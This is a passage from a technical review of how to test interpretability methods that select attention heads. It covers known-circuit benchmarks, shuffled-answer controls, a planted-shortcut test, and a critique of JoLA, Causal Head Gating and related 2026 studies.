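Testing a list of heads on a second dataset can show that the list doesn't generalize, but not how many of its heads are wrong or how many important heads it lacks. Counting those errors requires a model whose important heads are already known. Researchers have built small models for this purpose. They also use GPT-2 small, because others have worked out by hand which of its heads matter for one task.

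### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the selected heads that matter. Recall is the share of the important heads that the gates select. Suppose 20 of a model's 144 heads perform a task, and the gates select 25 heads, including 15 of those 20. Precision is 15/25 = 0.60 and recall is 15/20 = 0.75. A report should include both numbers, because opening every gate gives a recall of 1, and opening only the gate of one head that obviously matters gives a precision of 1.

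Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that these measures require a known answer. Their benchmark, *MIB*, tests methods that locate the parts of a model behind a behaviour. For ordinary models, it can only measure how closely the selected parts reproduce the full model's behaviour.

Many benchmarks report AUROC instead, which scores a whole ranking without a cut-off. AUROC can be high even when the list of selected heads is poor. If 10 of 1,024 heads matter and a method ranks them in places 31 to 40, each ranks above 984 of the 1,014 useless heads, so the AUROC is 0.97. Yet the top 30 heads are all false selections, and a list of 40 has a precision of 0.25. For someone who plans to use a list of 40 heads, precision at 40 is the more useful measure.

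### Where the known answers come from

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without any training. Two of its models became standard tests. One reverses a list, and the other, xproportion, outputs the fraction of x's seen so far. Xproportion has two layers with one head each and uses only the head in the second layer. Guessing at random whether each head matters would give a perfect answer one time in four, so a perfect score on xproportion's heads is weak evidence that gates select the right ones.

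Even for a compiled model, the right answer depends on the ablation method. In xproportion, the head uses only each token's position from the input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that resampling preserves this information, since positions are the same for every input, while zeroing deletes it. The connection from the input to the head therefore belongs in the answer under zero ablation but not under resampling. A team that tests ordinary output gates needs an answer derived with zero ablation.

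*InterpBench* (2024) trains its models on a task instead of compiling them, using extra losses that tie chosen components to the steps of a known program and penalise any influence from the other components. In its 16 main models, replacing a component outside the circuit with its mean has almost no effect on accuracy. This makes it unusually clear which components matter, but the models lack the redundancy that causes so much trouble in real ones, so a method can do well on them and still choose arbitrarily between two heads that do the same job in a real model.

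The third source is GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of choosing the recipient's name. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified by hand 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls this circuit the closest approximation to a known answer in a realistic language model.

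However, eight of the 26 heads are the backup heads described earlier. Suppose method A selects the other 18 heads and method B selects all 26. If the list of correct heads includes the backups, A has a recall of 18/26 = 0.69 and B scores perfectly. If the list excludes them, A scores perfectly and B has a precision of 0.69. Two more of the 26 heads lower the right name's score, so output gates trained on right answers should close them, but a comparison with the full list would count closing them as a mistake.

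The measurements used to support the known answer are also disputable. *InterpBench* tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 examples and found that some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Rankings also depend on the comparison prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that one of the four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranks second when the comparison prompt has three different names, but a standard ranking leaves all four out of the top 26 when the prompts merely swap words. The original test found that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, other reasonable versions of the test give results above 100% or below 0%.

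Researchers still use these models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares four methods, including a learned mask, on the IOI circuit and ten *InterpBench* tasks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on *InterpBench* to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do.

### How learned masks have scored

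*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) introduced subnetwork probing, which trains Hard-Concrete masks over a model's weights, neurons or layers together with a small classifier. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues adapted this method to search for circuits. They dropped the classifier, trained the mask to preserve the model's own predictions, and replaced the components it switched off with their values from another input. They compared the adapted method with their own, ACDC, on five known circuits, including IOI and the two Tracr models. ACDC had the higher AUROC on three of the five, and all the methods were very sensitive to the choice of replacement inputs.

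The methods performed poorly on the Tracr models partly because they replaced components with values from other inputs, while the answer key listed the connections that matter under zero ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with a matching key and with masks placed directly on connections. The learned mask, ACDC and a gradient-based method all recovered both circuits perfectly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, also recovered both with Hard-Concrete masks on connections, using zero ablation and the matching key.

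On GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues instead measured how far the predictions moved from the full model's after they removed 96.6% of the connections. On IOI with 200 training examples, the KL divergence (0 means identical predictions) was 0.25 for their masks, 0.92 for ACDC, and 3.47 for edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Choosing randomly between the two names would score about 0.69. The masks preserve the behaviour best, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit with perfect predictions can misrepresent how the full model computes them.

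Mueller and colleagues' benchmark can be used to compare the two kinds of score. They trained a model in the style of *InterpBench*, with 6 layers of 4 heads each, on a simplified version of IOI and measured how well each method ranks the model's true connections. They also ran the methods on GPT-2 small and measured the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. They trained their learned mask with uniform gradient sampling, a method from *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It produces half-open states in at most 25% of draws, less often than Hard-Concrete gates do.

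| Method | True connections in the known model (AUROC, higher is better) | Behaviour gap in GPT-2 small on IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, improved by averaging gradients over changed activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, improved by averaging gradients over changed inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

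The learned mask is clearly better than chance at finding true connections, but it is not the best method. The random ranking scored 0.44 when 0.5 is expected, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Separate patching had the smallest behaviour gap of any method in GPT-2 small, yet in the known model it tended to rank true connections below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because they ran it on too few examples. Although the two results come from different models, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a small behaviour gap as proof of a correct list.

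A later round of the benchmark didn't add to this evidence, because none of the new entries has a score on the model with known connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that starts Bhaskar and colleagues' masks from gradient-based scores instead of from scratch. Its behaviour gap on GPT-2 small was 0.03, the same as for the gradient-based scores alone.

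All of these scores are for connections, and they can't be read as scores for heads. Conmy and colleagues converted masks over components into connections by keeping every connection between two selected components. Suppose ten heads matter, each in a different layer, and the model uses 12 of the 45 possible connections between them. A perfect list of heads would keep all 45, so its precision for connections would be only 12/45 = 0.27. The benchmark's scores for "nodes", 0.30 and 0.62, don't show how well gates select heads either, because they come from gradient-based scores for single coordinates.

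Output gates would be easy to test directly on Mueller and colleagues' model, which has only 24 heads. Edit gates need a different reference list, because the known circuits list heads that the model uses, not heads where an edit works well. A team could make this list by fitting an edit at each of the 24 heads separately and ranking the heads by improvement on held-out data.

### When no head should be selected

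In some tests, no head should be selected, so every selected head is a false selection. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this kind of test on probes by giving each word a random label and checking whether a probe could learn the labels. A probe that learns them easily may be memorising, so its accuracy on a real task is weaker evidence of what the model represents.

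To test gates, the team shuffles the answers among the training questions, keeps every other setting the same, and trains the gates several times. If training on the real answers opens 40 gates and training on the shuffled ones opens 30 on average, up to three quarters of the 40 heads could be noise. A method with $K$ fixed at 40 returns 40 heads either way, so the team has to compare held-out scores instead.

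Shuffling preserves the answer format, so gates can still open because they make an allowed answer more likely. The team can avoid this by computing the loss from the allowed options only, with each option right equally often. Shuffling also raises the loss of a confident model. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.9, its average loss on shuffled answers is 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. Closing the output gate on a head the model uses can therefore lower the loss, and Causal Head Gating (CHG) would then label that head "interfering". An edit gate can open because its edit makes the model less certain. For output gates, the useful count is therefore the number of facilitating heads, while for edit gates it helps to check whether the edits only reduce confidence.

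A model with random weights avoids the second problem because it has no learned knowledge that could produce confident answers. The team keeps the architecture, shuffles the numbers within each weight matrix, and trains the gates as before. Any gain on held-out questions must then come from the gates or from patterns in the data.

This control matters because masks alone can make an untrained network perform well. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that gave an untrained network 86% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, chose which random weights to keep in a large image classifier and matched the performance of a smaller, conventionally trained network. In these cases the learning happens when the mask is chosen, so the masked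 network's performance isn't evidence of what the network had learned beforehand.

A mask over heads has far less capacity to do this than those image masks, which chose among hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of separate weights. Choosing 40 heads out of 1,024 is equivalent to making about 240 yes-or-no decisions. In principle, that is enough to fit random answers to 200 two-option questions. But with 2,000 questions, even the best choice of heads would almost certainly get no more than about 70% of the random answers right, and with 20,000 no more than about 56%. Real training would probably do worse, since most choices of heads produce similar predictions.

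These limits apply only to gates that are strictly on or off. Partly open gates can memorise more, and edit gates much more. With edits at 40 heads, JoLA would fit 10,240 numbers in addition to the gates and could well memorise 200 shuffled answers, so the team has to check results on held-out questions.

### Agreement with causal mediation analysis

When the right heads in a large model aren't known, a team can compare the gates with an independent method. Nam and colleagues compared CHG's scores with patching results from causal mediation analysis in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. For the six word tasks they also used with contrastive CHG, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's worked examples so that the model could no longer infer the task. They then restored one head's output at a time from the intact prompt and measured how much performance recovered.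 They counted a head as mediating if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. In a second comparison, on abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, they used the heads with statistically significant effects.

The mediating heads had higher CHG facilitation scores than the other heads, both for the word tasks ($t(23.05) = 8.52$) and for the patterns ($t(53.77) = 11.18$). Differences this large would be very unlikely by chance. Mediation analysis swaps in outputs from another prompt instead of training gates, so its agreement with CHG is good evidence that CHG detects a real property of these heads.

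It is much weaker evidence about false selections, because each head's score was its maximum over 10 fits for each word task or 20 for each pattern task. Suppose a useless head scores at least 0.5 by chance in 10% of fits. The chance that its maximum is at least 0.5 would be 65% with 10 fits and 88% with 20. With 600 useless heads, that would be about 390 false selections with 10 fits and 530 with 20.

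Both groups' scores are maxima, so taking the maximum doesn't by itself create the difference between the groups. It may even hide part of that difference by pushing many scores toward 1. But a t-test compares average scores, so the t-value can be large even when hundreds of non-mediating heads also score above 0.5.

Nam and colleagues describe mediation analysis as precise but likely to miss heads, and CHG as less precise but likely to find them. On that view, the comparison mainly tests CHG's recall. It can't measure CHG's precision, because some of the non-mediating heads may also matter. A more informative report would give the share of mediating heads that score at least 0.5 in a single fit, and the same share for all other heads.

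### Planting a shortcut

A team can also plant a shortcut in a large model so that the right heads are known. It picks four heads, freezes everything else, and trains only those heads' weights on questions where an irrelevant word, such as "kindly", appears whenever the right answer is C. Training continues until the model tends to answer C when the word appears, whatever the question. To confirm that the new weights cause this tendency, the team restores the four heads' original weights, which should remove it.

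The team then trains output gates in three settings:

| Model | Questions used to train the gates | Expected result for the four heads |
|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | "Kindly" appears only when C is right | Gates open |
| With the shortcut | "Kindly" appears at random | Gates close, because the heads cause mistakes |
| Original | "Kindly" appears only when C is right | Gates open no more often than for similar heads |

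If the gates select 40 of 1,024 heads, finding three or four of the four planted heads among them would be clear evidence that the gates detect the shortcut, since 40 heads chosen at random would include only 0.16 of the planted heads on average. The gates also need to be tested on the original model, because the team might have picked heads that already help with the questions. If the gates miss the planted heads in the first setting, the model may answer well enough without the cue. Harder questions would force it to rely on the shortcut more.

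Recall is easier to interpret than precision in this test. Selecting a head that wasn't planted isn't necessarily a mistake, because earlier heads may carry the word "kindly" to the planted ones, and others may answer the questions properly. The team can ablate each extra head and check whether the model responds less to the cue, answers fewer questions correctly when the cue is absent, or does neither.

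A head that already exploits the cue may need no edit, so the planted heads are not the right answer for edit gates. To test those gates, the team can plant the cue only in the training questions and not in the model. The earlier tests with misleading cues then show which edits make the model follow the cue.

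## Checking a published case from start to finish

JoLA, the edit-gate method, is a useful case to check in full because its developers make two claims: that learned gates improve a model's scores when training examples are scarce, and that the heads whose gates stay open encode information relevant to the task. Nearly all of their experiments address the first claim.

### What the experiments show about scores

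Lai and colleagues tested JoLA on 26 tasks: eight sets of commonsense questions, 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten options each) and four writing tasks, such as turning facts about a restaurant into a sentence. They drew 200 training examples per task. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on the commonsense questions was 53.70% without edits, 66.58% with LoRA and 70.55% with JoLA. On MMLU-Pro, the scores were 40.00%, 42.07% and 47.00%. With Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA lowered the commonsense score slightly, from 78.65% to 78.28%, while JoLA raised it to 82.40%.

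This is good evidence that JoLA helps on average, but the size of its lead over LoRA is less certain. Lai and colleagues averaged each baseline's results over five sets of hyperparameters, because tuning every method on every task would have taken too long. Someone using LoRA would pick the best settings rather than average the results. Lai and colleagues describe only one training configuration for JoLA and give no spread across repeated runs.

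The averages also obscure the tasks that didn't improve. Llama scored 76.01% on PIQA both before and after the edits, and its biology score fell from 75% to 70%. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, Qwen fell from 76.56% to 75.79%. On tasks like these, there is no improvement to attribute to the open heads.

Some of the improvement elsewhere probably comes from the answer format, as in the WinoGrande example. In a case study in the appendix, the unedited Llama model responds to a science question by copying all the options instead of giving a label. In another, the unedited Qwen model writes a rambling advertisement for a pub, while the edited model writes one short sentence. Both edits are useful, but neither example shows that the model gained knowledge or reasoning ability.

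### Results with and without gates

Lai and colleagues also trained the edits without gates on six of the tasks, and they report that the gated version did significantly better. They suggest that the gates prevent edits to heads where an edit would disrupt the model.

Overfitting is a simpler explanation, since training without gates fits 262,144 numbers to 200 examples. Fitting fewer numbers would help even if the heads were chosen arbitrarily. So would the gates' random opening and closing during training, which may work much like dropout. One could train edits at a fixed random set of the same number of heads to separate these explanations. Without that comparison, the result supports using gates but provides little evidence about the heads they select.

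The results for larger datasets fit the overfitting explanation. In their conference slides, Lai and colleagues show JoLA well ahead of LoRA with 100 to 1,000 examples, but LoRA modestly ahead with 20,000 to 100,000. We would expect this if JoLA's main advantage is having few parameters to fit.

### The comparison with other ways of selecting heads

Lai and colleagues compared JoLA with three methods from the pruning literature. SMP trains a separate network to rank heads, DSP selects a fixed number of them, and PASS trains gates that end up almost entirely on or off. The table combines the scores from the slides with the unedited model's scores from the paper.

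| Model and task | Unedited | SMP | DSP | PASS | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SIQA | 76.56 | 56.80 | 55.73 | 54.89 | 75.79 |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 62.35 | 51.82 | 51.01 | 50.51 | 69.69 |
| Llama, SIQA | 42.78 | 50.36 | 51.05 | 50.61 | 66.22 |
| Llama, physics | 24.00 | 12.00 | 11.00 | 13.29 | 46.00 |

JoLA wins every comparison by a wide margin, which is a little suspicious. In both models, each of the other methods scores below the unedited model on at least three of the six tasks. On physics, where guessing would score about 10%, Llama scores barely above chance with them.

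Removing heads could cause such drops, since all three methods were designed for pruning. Badly fitted edits could also cause them, since LoFiT, which edits head outputs without removing any heads, scored only 7% on physics. Lai and colleagues don't say whether they fitted JoLA's edits at the heads that the other methods chose. If they didn't, the comparison can't separate the effect of which heads were chosen from the effect of what was done to them. A fair comparison would fit the same kind of edit, with the same training budget, at the heads each method chose.

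### What the closing gates show

On OBQA, a set of elementary science questions, Lai and colleagues tracked the probability that a gate is closed. All gates start open, and this probability rises during training. They interpret this as redundant heads gradually closing while heads that encode task-relevant information stay active.

But the sparsity penalty pushes every gate toward closed from the first step, so the curve would probably rise on shuffled answers too. Comparing the two curves would show how much of the rise depends on the real answers.

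The slides contain the only published information about which heads stay open. They map all 1,024 heads at five points between batch 1 and batch 48. Most gates are closed by the end, and the gates on scaling vectors close more often than those on offsets. This agrees with another of the team's experiments, in which offsets improved scores more than scaling did. The maps don't show whether a second run would leave the same heads open.

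The paper and its appendices contain no list or count of the open heads. They also omit the value of the sparsity weight and the cut-off below which an edit counts as closed. (The slides cite appendix sections that don't match those of the preprint, so another version may contain more.)

### The missing checks and what they would cost

Most of the evidence for the claim about task-relevant information is missing. Lai and colleagues don't report ablating the open heads in the unedited model, fitting edits at random heads, trying one task's heads on another task, or comparing the open heads from two runs. They fixed the seed for drawing training examples at 42, so every run on a task used the same 200 examples. A paper can show improved scores without these checks, but it needs them to support a claim about what the heads encode.

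The plan below tests whether the model uses the open heads and whether they are unusually good places to edit. The claim, taken literally, could be tested with a classifier that reads task information from the open heads, but that would be a weak test because random heads from the same layers did at least as well in Quirke's study. The plan assumes a model with 1,024 heads, 40 of them open after one finished run, and the same two GPU-hours per training run as before.

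| Step | Test | New training runs | Result that should stop or narrow the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the gain into answer format and choice of answer | 0 | The gain is all format |
| 2 | Ablate the 40 heads in the unedited model, then 99 layer-matched sets | 0 | Five matched sets do as much damage |
| 3 | Retrain the gates on two new samples, and once on shuffled answers | 3 | The lists overlap no more than chance, or shuffled answers open as many gates |
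| 4 | Refit edits at the 40 heads and at up to 99 layer-matched sets | 6 to 100 | Five matched sets work as well |
| 5 | Retrain with nine more seeds, then on seven more samples | 16 | Few heads return in most runs |
| 6 | Test the 40 heads on a second dataset | 23 | They do no better than matched heads there |

Steps 1 and 2 use the finished run. Ablating 100 sets on 500 held-out questions takes 50,000 forward passes, or about 21 minutes if the model processes 40 questions per second. If ablating the selected heads does no more damage than ablating matched ones, the team has no evidence that the original model depends on the selected heads, although backup heads could be masking an effect. The team can still continue with the narrower claim that the selected heads are good places to edit.

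In step 3, without matching by layer, two random lists of 40 heads would share 1.6 heads on average, and five or more in only about 2% of cases. If the overlap is near chance, the team shouldn't name individual heads. The set as a whole might still be useful, because the model could have many good sets of 40.

Step 4 takes the most compute, but it can end early. With 20 matched sets, $p$ can't be below 0.048, and a single matched set that works as well as the selection raises it to 0.095. With 99 sets, $p$ can reach 0.01. But once five matched sets have worked as well as the selected heads, the team can stop, because $p$ will be at least $6/100$ regardless of the remaining results. If half of all matched sets are as good as the selection, this takes ten refits on average. The team should fit all of these edits on a sample that wasn't used to train the gates.

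This step comes before the remaining seeds because it is the most likely to fail, given how often random heads matched the chosen ones in Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment. Showing that ten seeds select the same heads is of little use if any other heads would work as well.

After step 5, the team will have results from ten seeds on the original sample and from ten different samples. The team should report how often the gates select each head across seeds and, separately, across samples.

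Step 6 takes 23 runs. One trains new gates on the second dataset, which should have a different answer format. The other 22 fit edits on that dataset, one at the original list, one at the new list and one at each of 20 matched sets. Using 99 matched sets instead of 20 would add 79 runs.

The whole plan needs at most 142 training runs, or about 284 GPU-hours. A selection that fails step 4 after ten matched sets uses only 14 runs, or 28 GPU-hours. Testing five settings for each of JoLA's six baselines on 26 tasks and two models would take 1,560 runs, though not all of them involve training. Adding the missing checks for one task and one model would therefore have increased the number of runs by less than a tenth.

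### The same checks in other studies

Three studies from September and October 2026 also train gates on attention heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) uses output gates to find heads that a model can do without, then removes them to stop the model reciting its training data. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Causal Head Gating to look for heads that cause confident errors. *AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends JoLA to Whisper, a speech recognition model that sometimes writes text when nobody is speaking.

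| Study | Ablates the selected heads in the original model | Compares them with random heads | Checks whether the same heads return | Tests the heads on a second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Removes the closed heads, not the open ones | Five sets of equal size, with no mention of layers | No | Trains on two datasets and gets different lists, but gives no overlap |
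| Ren and colleagues | Yes, all together | Yes, but the size of the random set is unclear | No, gives only the spread of scores | No |
| Shankar and colleagues | No | No | No | Tests the edits, but not the choice of heads |

None of the four reports training gates on shuffled answers or on a model with known heads.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used learned gates to choose 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, then removed them. The number of memorised passages the model continued word for word from their first 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles (the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better) improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads left even fewer memorised passages, 330, but raised perplexity to 146.82. The gates therefore selected heads that the model can lose while still predicting Wikipedia text. That is useful, but it doesn't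 show that the removed heads specialise in memorised text, because removing random heads suppresses it too. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads.

The paper's random-removal control for GPT-2 XL needs checking. The paper reports the same average memorisation counts (140, 330 and 910 for three prompt lengths) in two experiments that kept different numbers of heads, 471 and 642. Such a match is very unlikely, so one set of numbers may be a copying error.

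Ren and colleagues zeroed ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B and got 61.2% accuracy on MMLU. Zeroing a "size-matched" random set gave 21.1%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Losing ten random heads probably wouldn't do that much damage, since zeroing five random heads in the same model lowered the score by only about 6% in the maths experiment described at the start. They probably matched the random set to the much larger mask they had before cutting the list to ten. That mask gave a similar accuracy, 21.9%. If so, the comparison shows nothing about the choice of the ten heads.

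There are other reasons to doubt that these ten heads cause confident errors. Ren and colleagues fit each set of gates on at most ten examples, then rank heads by the larger of the two gate values from CHG's opposite fits. This would put an irrelevant head, with values of 0.99 and 0.02, near the top and a head that interferes, with low values in both fits, near the bottom. After the intervention, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank less on confident errors than on right answers given with low confidence. The method may still improve calibration, but it doesn't seem specific to the errors it targets.

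### Keeping the best gates seen during training

At each of 1,000 training steps, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compare the gated model with the original on a batch of eight text sequences. They keep the gates from the step with the lowest perplexity ratio rather than those from the end of training, which favors steps whose batch happened to give a low ratio.

Every gate starts with a logit of 5.0 and closes when the logit falls below 0. With the paper's optimiser and a constant learning rate of 0.01, that takes roughly 500 steps, so the candidate settings with closed gates come from the second half of training. Suppose the choice of batch adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats to the loss. The best of 500 equally good settings would then look about 0.06 nats better than it is, or about 6% lower in perplexity. A setting that is truly a few per cent worse than its rivals could easily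 be selected.

The final perplexities are measured on separate text, so this luck doesn't improve the reported scores, but it can still affect the list of heads. The rule also ignores how many heads are open, so the number left in GPT-2 XL, 471, depends partly on which step had the luckiest batch. If the gates had settled by then, neighbouring steps would give nearly the same list, and the choice of step would matter little. Comparing the lists from the last few hundred steps would show whether this is so. A better rule would take the ten best steps, measure all ten gate settings on a few thousand fresh sequences, and keep the setting that performs best.

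### Silence as a shortcut

For one experiment, Shankar and colleagues trained on about 105 hours of recordings without speech, all paired with empty transcripts. Any edit that makes the model output no text lowers this loss, so the result depends on whether the edited model still transcribes real speech.

The experiment compared JoLA with AURA, and both methods edited the heads that connect the text being written to the audio. AURA adds a second gate that changes from token to token, depending on how the head distributes its attention. After 15 passes through the training data, JoLA had cut the share of speech-free recordings for which Whisper invents text from 89.18% to 2.01%, and AURA to 1.94%. But JoLA raised the word error rate on clean speech from 1.91% to 4.11%, while AURA raised it to 2.29%. After 25 passes, JoLA's error rate was 15.21%. Testing only on recordings without speech would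 have missed this damage.

Shankar and colleagues also fine-tuned three heads of a different kind, which attend only to the text written so far. This cut the share to 2.10%, and the word error rate on clean speech was also 2.10%. Changes at two places in the network fixed the fault about equally well, so neither result shows which heads cause it.

Silence also affects the results of their experiment on TED talks. Fine-tuning the whole model lowered the word error rate from 12.4% to 8.2%, but 314 of the 1,469 test segments have empty transcripts. On the segments that contain speech, the error rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.4%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from learning to write nothing for the empty segments. AURA reached 7.8% on the same test, but they don't report its error rate separately for the segments with speech. If gates trained on this dataset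 selected 40 heads, it would probably be wrong to call them "transcription heads".
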